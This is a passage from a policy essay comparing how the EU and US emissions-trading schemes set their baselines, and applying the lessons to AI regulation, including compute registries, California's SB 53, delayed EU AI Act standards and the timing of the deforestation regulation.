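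surplus = (allowances − emissions without the market) + (emissions without the market − actual emissions)

The first bracket is over-allocation, and the second is abatement, the real reduction in emissions. Both depend on what emissions would have been without the market, which nobody can observe.

To estimate that figure, Ellerman and Buchner started with the companies' own past emissions, 2,078 million tonnes in about 2002. The economy had grown since then, and energy efficiency was improving more slowly than in the 1990s, so they assumed emissions would have risen by 1% to 2% a year. That gives 2,140 to 2,210 million tonnes in 2005, or 130 to 200 million more than sites actually emitted. Abatement on that scale would exceed the surplus, so by this definition governments would have issued too few allowances across the EU as a whole.

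But the calculation starts from the same unverified data that caused the dispute. If companies overstated their past emissions by 1%, about 21 million tonnes of the apparent abatement disappear. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that the figures would have to be about 6% too high overall, and 12% too high in eastern Europe, for there to have been no abatement, which they thought unlikely. They finally estimated abatement at 50 to 200 million tonnes, and suggested about 70 million as a reasonable but arbitrary figure. In the equation above, 70 million tonnes of abatement would leave about 11 million tonnes of net over-allocation.

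They also looked for over-allocation country by country. Where nearly every site has spare allowances, as in Lithuania, efficient companies alone probably can't explain the surplus. Countries with this pattern issued 29% of all allowances and may have over-allocated by up to 100 million. The net figure for the EU can still be much smaller, because other countries issued too few.

The evidence that some abatement occurred is fairly strong. Companies paid a substantial price for carbon in 2005, and emissions were below the declared baseline even though these industries were producing more than in 2002. The amount of abatement is much less certain. Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used historical industrial data and a different statistical method. They also found both abatement and over-allocation, along with too few allowances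 in some places and inflated emissions in others.

The price fall doesn't settle the argument. The number of allowances had been public since mid-2005, so the news was about emissions. Traders might have overestimated how much companies would have emitted without the scheme, or underestimated how much they would cut. A measured baseline doesn't guarantee a stable price, since American traders were similarly surprised when the first sulphur dioxide auction revealed much less demand than they had expected.

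### The defence of Europe's order

The pilot produced the emissions data that Europe had lacked. In late 2006 the Commission used verified 2005 emissions to judge governments' plans for 2008 to 2012, and cut the proposed totals by about a tenth. If the EU had waited for several years of verified figures before issuing allowances, it would have had to collect them without a market that gave companies a reason to take part.

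The expiry of the pilot's allowances made the 2007 price collapse worse, but it limited the damage by keeping the surplus out of the second phase. By contrast, companies could carry allowances forward from 2012, and after the financial crisis reduced industrial output, a surplus of roughly two billion allowances depressed the price for years. The second phase's limits had started from verified data, which couldn't account for a future recession.

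During the trial, power companies raised electricity prices to reflect the value of allowances they had received free, so customers paid for a limit that turned out to be loose. A trial whose results will determine later limits also gives companies a reason to keep their emissions high while it lasts. The Americans avoided this problem by using past years as the baseline.

### What carries over to AI

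The two markets differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much a measured baseline helps. One legislature demanded deep cuts from American power plants, while 25 European governments set modest limits for many industries. The comparison still supports some narrower conclusions.

Records made before a rule was proposed are more trustworthy than declarations made to obtain a share of what the rule allocates. If a treaty ever limited each country's computing power, past sales and delivery records would be a better starting point than a new declaration, though some chips would still be missing from the count of a country's opening stock.

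The missing-data rule could apply to the logs of a training run. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed and perform 9.3 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had lost the logs for 20 of those days, a regulator could assume that the chips ran at full speed on those days. The total would rise to 1.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold, so the developer would have a good reason to keep its logs. But this would work only for chips that the regulator already knew were in use, just as EPA can fill a gap in the readings only because it has a record of every boiler.

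A trial period can create a baseline if its permits expire and regulators keep the data. For AI, regulators could require companies to report their compute use for a year before imposing any limit that depended on those reports. Companies might still inflate their figures if they expected a larger quota in return, as European factories had reason to do in 2004.

Pollution was also much easier to measure. Phase I of the American programme began with 110 plants, none of which could quickly move abroad, and a ton of sulphur dioxide is the same at every plant. The sulphur content of a plant's coal also provides a rough check on its emissions monitor. An AI developer, by contrast, can split a training run between data centres in several countries, and two runs with the same number of operations can produce models with very different abilities.

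## Whether the rule or the registry should come first

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI face the same choice as the designers of the two emissions markets. They can finish a registry before imposing a duty, or impose the duty first and expect the registry to follow. They can also start with a light duty, such as registration, and add limits once they have data. The choice also arises for measurement standards, and a lack of standards delayed the EU's high-risk rules more than the lack of a database did.

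### Registry first

The argument for finishing the registry first has four premises:

1. A duty changes what companies do only if someone can find out who has broken it.
2. Officials can't find out without a list to consult or a standard to measure against.
3. Until they can, honest companies pay to comply while dishonest competitors save the money.
4. Companies that see others ignore a law without consequences start to ignore it too.

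In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the problem in the second premise. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives the state no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the group criticises the law as too weak, so it would presumably want better checks rather than a delay in the law taking effect.

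The first premise is too strong, because companies obey some duties that nobody checks. They do so because a customer may ask or a court may read their files. New York City's hiring law fits the third premise better, since employers that posted bad audits took a bigger risk than those that posted nothing.

The argument also takes for granted that someone will build a registry that no rule yet requires.

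### Rule first

Those who would put the rule first argue that a registry costs money, and that the people who would pay for it gain little until a law requires someone to use it. Companies, for example, rushed to get identification codes only when they were about to lose the right to trade without them. On this view, a legal duty creates demand for the registry, and waiting for perfect records leaves people unprotected.

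The EU's deforestation regulation provides some of the best evidence. Legislators adopted it in 2023 to keep coffee, cocoa, palm oil and four other commodities off the EU market if they come from recently cleared forest. Companies must trace their goods to the land that produced them, and many must file a statement in an EU information system.

The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) cites Brack's report for the non-profit Forest Trends, *How the EUDR Is Already Driving Forest Governance Reform*. By February 2026, at least 25 producer countries were running more than 60 government projects linked to the regulation. Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and connected farmers' registrations to export data, and Ethiopia has a digital system that tracks coffee from farm to export.

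The Commission was defending its own law, and the EU and its member states helped pay for a substantial part of this work, so the duty can't be the only reason it was done. But no company had to comply yet when Forest Trends counted the projects. A future duty can therefore get people to build records, as long as they believe it will take effect.

Legislators can bring the two positions closer together by passing a rule first, which creates demand for the registry, and applying it later, which gives people time to build it. The two sides would still disagree about what should happen if the start date approaches and the registry isn't ready.

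### Light duty first

California chose a light duty after rejecting a heavier one. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to be able to shut down their models and to submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that he considered the bill too sweeping and out of step with the pace of the technology. But he also warned in his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

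*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave society open to serious harm. The case for a light duty offers a way out:

1. Registration and disclosure cost little, even if they turn out to be unnecessary.
2. They give lawmakers evidence that they would otherwise lack.
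3. Lawmakers will use the evidence to set limits where it shows a need for them.

Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their "trust but verify" approach. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, praised the resulting law for its "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes a strategy of starting with structured transparency and building an evidence base. This agreement carries less weight because Singer was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify* and Phillips-Robins was a co-writer.

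The first premise is plausible for a form that collects names and plans, though it covers only the burden of the duty itself. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model while the evidence comes in. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether rules centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all. It compares the act, SB 53, with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement.

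The second premise depends on the quality of what companies disclose. If nobody checks those disclosures, lawmakers may base their limits on a large collection of self-declarations, as European governments did with factories' unverified emissions figures.

The weakest premise is that limits will follow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general make further rules. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology only makes recommendations to the legislature, so a new limit would generally need a new law. Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026 because of the Hugging Face hack, and apparently did not rely on the law's incident reports. But the light duty has grown in two other states, with New York adding registration and Illinois adding audits.

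### Europe's missing standards

The EU's high-risk rules test all three arguments. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. Without such a standard, the hiring firm has to work out for itself how accurate its software must be and then defend its answer.

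According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated its request that June and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, so the hiring firm can't learn from it how accurate a ranking should be. The other standards were still in development.

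In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed making the start of the high-risk duties depend on the availability of standards or other help. According to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the Commission would first have to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The proposal also set long-stop dates, on which the duties would start whether or not the measures were ready.

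| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| In regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

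Cuatrecasas reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the condition. They kept the long-stop dates and made them the only start dates. In the amending regulation, they explain that they wanted legal certainty and no further delays.

Under the Commission's plan, a confirmation on 1 March 2027 would have started the hiring rules on 1 September, three months earlier than under the final law. But only one standard had been published by October 2026, so an early start would probably have required the Commission to rely on its own guidelines, which the proposal allowed.

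This history is evidence against a simple version of "rule first", because a law with a firm date and a formal request got people working on standards but didn't get them to finish. It only partly supports "registry first", because the standards make compliance easier but aren't required for it. Providers could have met the requirements in August 2026 without them, though at greater expense and with less confidence that authorities would agree they had complied.

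Delay also does lasting damage. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities warned that postponement would leave more systems exempt from the Act because they would already be on the market when its rules took effect. If companies launched 100 high-risk products a month (an invented figure), the extra 16 months would exempt another 1,600.

The same opinion suggested a version of "light duty first", inviting legislators to consider keeping some obligations, such as transparency, on the original timetable. A provider can tell its customers what a product is for and where it tends to fail without a European standard. The legislators postponed those duties along with the rest. Registration kept its original date, but its database was unfinished.

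### What the start date does to those who write the standards

CEN and CENELEC work through committees of experts, many of them from companies that will have to follow the standards. The date the duties start therefore affects how much those companies gain or lose if the committees work slowly.

Under the Commission's proposal, companies could have had an incentive to delay the standards. Each month of delay might have postponed their duties by a month, so a company could have gained time by raising one more objection in committee. But the Commission could have confirmed readiness without the standards, using guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself. Companies in sensitive areas would also have gained nothing from further delay after 2 June 2027, six months before the long-stop date.

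A fixed date reverses the incentive. If the standards are late, the duties start anyway and companies have to comply without the presumption, so their experts have a reason to finish. But the original law also had a fixed date, and it didn't work. Each company pays for its own expert's time while the whole industry benefits, and the standards bodies face no penalty under the Act for missing a deadline. Companies may also have expected legislators to move the date, as they eventually did.

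Another weakness of the Commission's condition was that "adequate" was vague. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys expected disputes over what had to be in place before the Commission could confirm readiness. For example, standards might cover accuracy but not human oversight. The Commission would also have had to judge whether its own guidelines were adequate. Even so, Kennedys listed the mechanism among the changes most likely to pass.

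### The deforestation law's moving date

The deforestation regulation originally had a fixed date too, 30 December 2024 for larger companies. That month, legislators postponed it by a year. In October 2025 the Commission proposed more changes to the timetable, following concerns about the information system and calls for simpler rules, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. Under that proposal, large companies' duties would still have started in December 2025. Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *EUDR delayed again* (2025), an article in a Dutch food industry magazine, reports that Parliament and the Council then gave large companies until 30 December 2026, and micro and small companies until 30 June 2027. It gives the instability of the information system as the main reason for the delay.

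Legislators also reduced the load on the system. According to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*, the smallest producers in low-risk countries submit a single simplified declaration under the new rules. Larger companies further down the supply chain must register but no longer file their own statements. Asking for less data is an alternative to waiting when a database can't handle the load, although officials then have fewer entries to compare.

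The December 2025 amendment also required the Commission to review the regulation's burden by 30 April 2026 and, if appropriate, propose new legislation. Trellis' *Europe anti-deforestation law delayed* pointed out that the rules could therefore change again before they took effect. A spokesman for the supermarket chain ALDI Nord told Trellis that important duties were still unclear and that the company had to work from assumptions.

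A company in this position has to weigh two possible mistakes. If it prepares and the date moves, it may waste some of its work. If it waits and the date holds, it will be unprepared. Ignoring everything else, waiting is cheaper when:

chance of another delay × wasted work > chance that the date holds × cost of being unprepared

Suppose a company would waste €100,000 by preparing for a rule that is then delayed, and would lose €300,000 by being unprepared when the rule takes effect. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of another delay is above 75%. If weak enforcement cuts the cost of being unprepared to €50,000, that threshold falls to 33%. Each postponement makes the next one seem more likely, so companies have less reason to prepare for a fixed date each time legislators move it.

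The European Commission seems to have recognised this in its May 2026 review, where it declined to propose further changes to the basic law, citing legal certainty. It estimated that the simplifications so far would cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75% from their initial level. It has since adopted detailed technical rules for the information system, according to the regulatory news service CDX.

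When Euronews published *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) at the end of October, the start date was still 30 December. If that date holds, the first large wave of filings will show whether two extra years were enough to fix the system.

### Drafting devices

A law can prepare for a late registry in several ways, each with its own risk.

| Device | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
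|---|---|---|
| Availability trigger: the duty starts a set time after an authority confirms that the registry or standard is ready | Companies owe a duty that they can't meet | Whoever controls the condition can hold up the duty |
| Fixed date | Delay without end | The date arrives before the registry does, or legislators move it at the last minute |
| Long-stop date added to a trigger | Delay without end | Everyone plans for the last possible date |
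| Staging by risk or size | The hardest cases hold up all the others | Later groups never join, or companies reclassify themselves to start later |
| Interim records: companies keep dated files until the registry opens | Evidence from the waiting period disappears | Files arrive in incompatible formats, and the pressure to finish the registry falls |
| Review clause | A bad rule stays in force after the data show that it is bad | Companies lobby and wait instead of preparing |

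A trigger works better if the law lists exactly what must be ready and lets someone who isn't responsible for the work decide whether it is. For the hiring rules, the list might include a working database and standards on accuracy, data and human oversight. Each item could trigger only the duties that depend on it, so that a late standard on oversight wouldn't delay registration. The EU's medical device database was delayed for years because its original trigger required every part to work.

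Staging needs a good measure of risk. The deforestation regulation stages its duties mainly by company size, which makes sense if a small farmer struggles more with the paperwork and ships less coffee. Size works less well for AI. The EDPB and EDPS point out in their opinion that AI products scale easily, so a provider's headcount may be a poor guide to the harm it could cause. A firm of ten people can sell software that ranks a million applicants. Rules can also add products later. CDX reports that the deforestation rules will not cover soluble coffee and other additions until 30 December 2027.

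Interim records are cheap and would cover products first sold before the AI Act's database opens. A clause could require the hiring firm to fill in the database's fields on the day of its first sale, keep the dated file, and upload it within 60 days of the database opening. Officials would have to publish the format early, as American regulators did with their interim company codes. They would also need to spot-check some files during the wait, because companies could otherwise write them all in the final week.

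A review clause does less harm if it limits what the review can change, for example by allowing revisions to the data fields or the threshold but not the start date. The deforestation law has another useful safeguard. Linklaters' *EU changes to deforestation regulation reach the finish line* reports that, before the law applies, national authorities must share information about serious faults in the information system. That gives legislators evidence about the system, so they don't have to rely on complaints from companies that would benefit from a delay.

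### Objections to registries themselves

Simple registry entries appear to cost companies little, though cost is the most common complaint of critics who want no registry at all. The EDPB and EDPS note that when the Commission proposed to drop registration for systems that providers consider exempt, its staff estimated that at most 1,485 companies would save €100 each. That is €148,500 a year. Ten years of those savings would be only half a percent of €297 million, the Commission's lowest estimate of savings from the whole package.

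Costs rise when an entry requires evidence from many other people, such as the farm locations that the deforestation law requires. Governments also have to pay staff to use the information they collect, and a registry without them would cost less but be mostly useless. The European Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for the new supervisory work in its proposal, only 15 of whom could come from existing posts.

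Leaks are a more serious worry. A register that described how developers protect their models, or where the largest stocks of chips are, would be valuable to thieves and foreign spies. The amended AI Act allows the AI Office to use information from its investigations only to apply the Act, and it doesn't automatically let companies that ask to see a case file read a competitor's business secrets. Neither rule protects the information from hackers.

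The safest approach is to collect less. A developer could keep its security plan and file only a hash of it. An inspector who later asked for the plan could use the hash to check that the developer hadn't changed it since filing. But nobody in government would read the plan until something prompted them to ask for it.

A registry can also create false confidence. A minister whose registry lists 600 systems may feel little need to look for the 400 that are missing. Publishing an estimate of coverage next to the number of entries would help, and the Dutch auditors showed that a government can produce one. The danger grows if a light law replaces stricter ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to using SB 53 as a national standard partly because it lacks verification, and quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

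The last objection is that opponents of a rule can call for better data indefinitely. Delay has critics on both sides. The EU's data protection authorities feared its effect on people's rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing that problem.

The missing standards were a real reason to delay the AI rules, and even the data protection authorities accepted that some of the reasons for the delay might be at least partly objective. The deforestation case is more mixed. An unstable information system could justify a pause for repairs, but it doesn't explain why legislators also ordered a review of the law's administrative burden.

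One way to tell a real problem from a delaying tactic is to ask whoever wants the delay what is missing, who will supply it and by when. The amended AI Act contains only some of these answers. According to its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, the Commission should have standards and guidance in place in time, but the Act sets no penalty if the Commission fails. The hiring firm's duties will apply from 2 December 2027 even if the standards and guidance are not ready, unless legislators move the date again.
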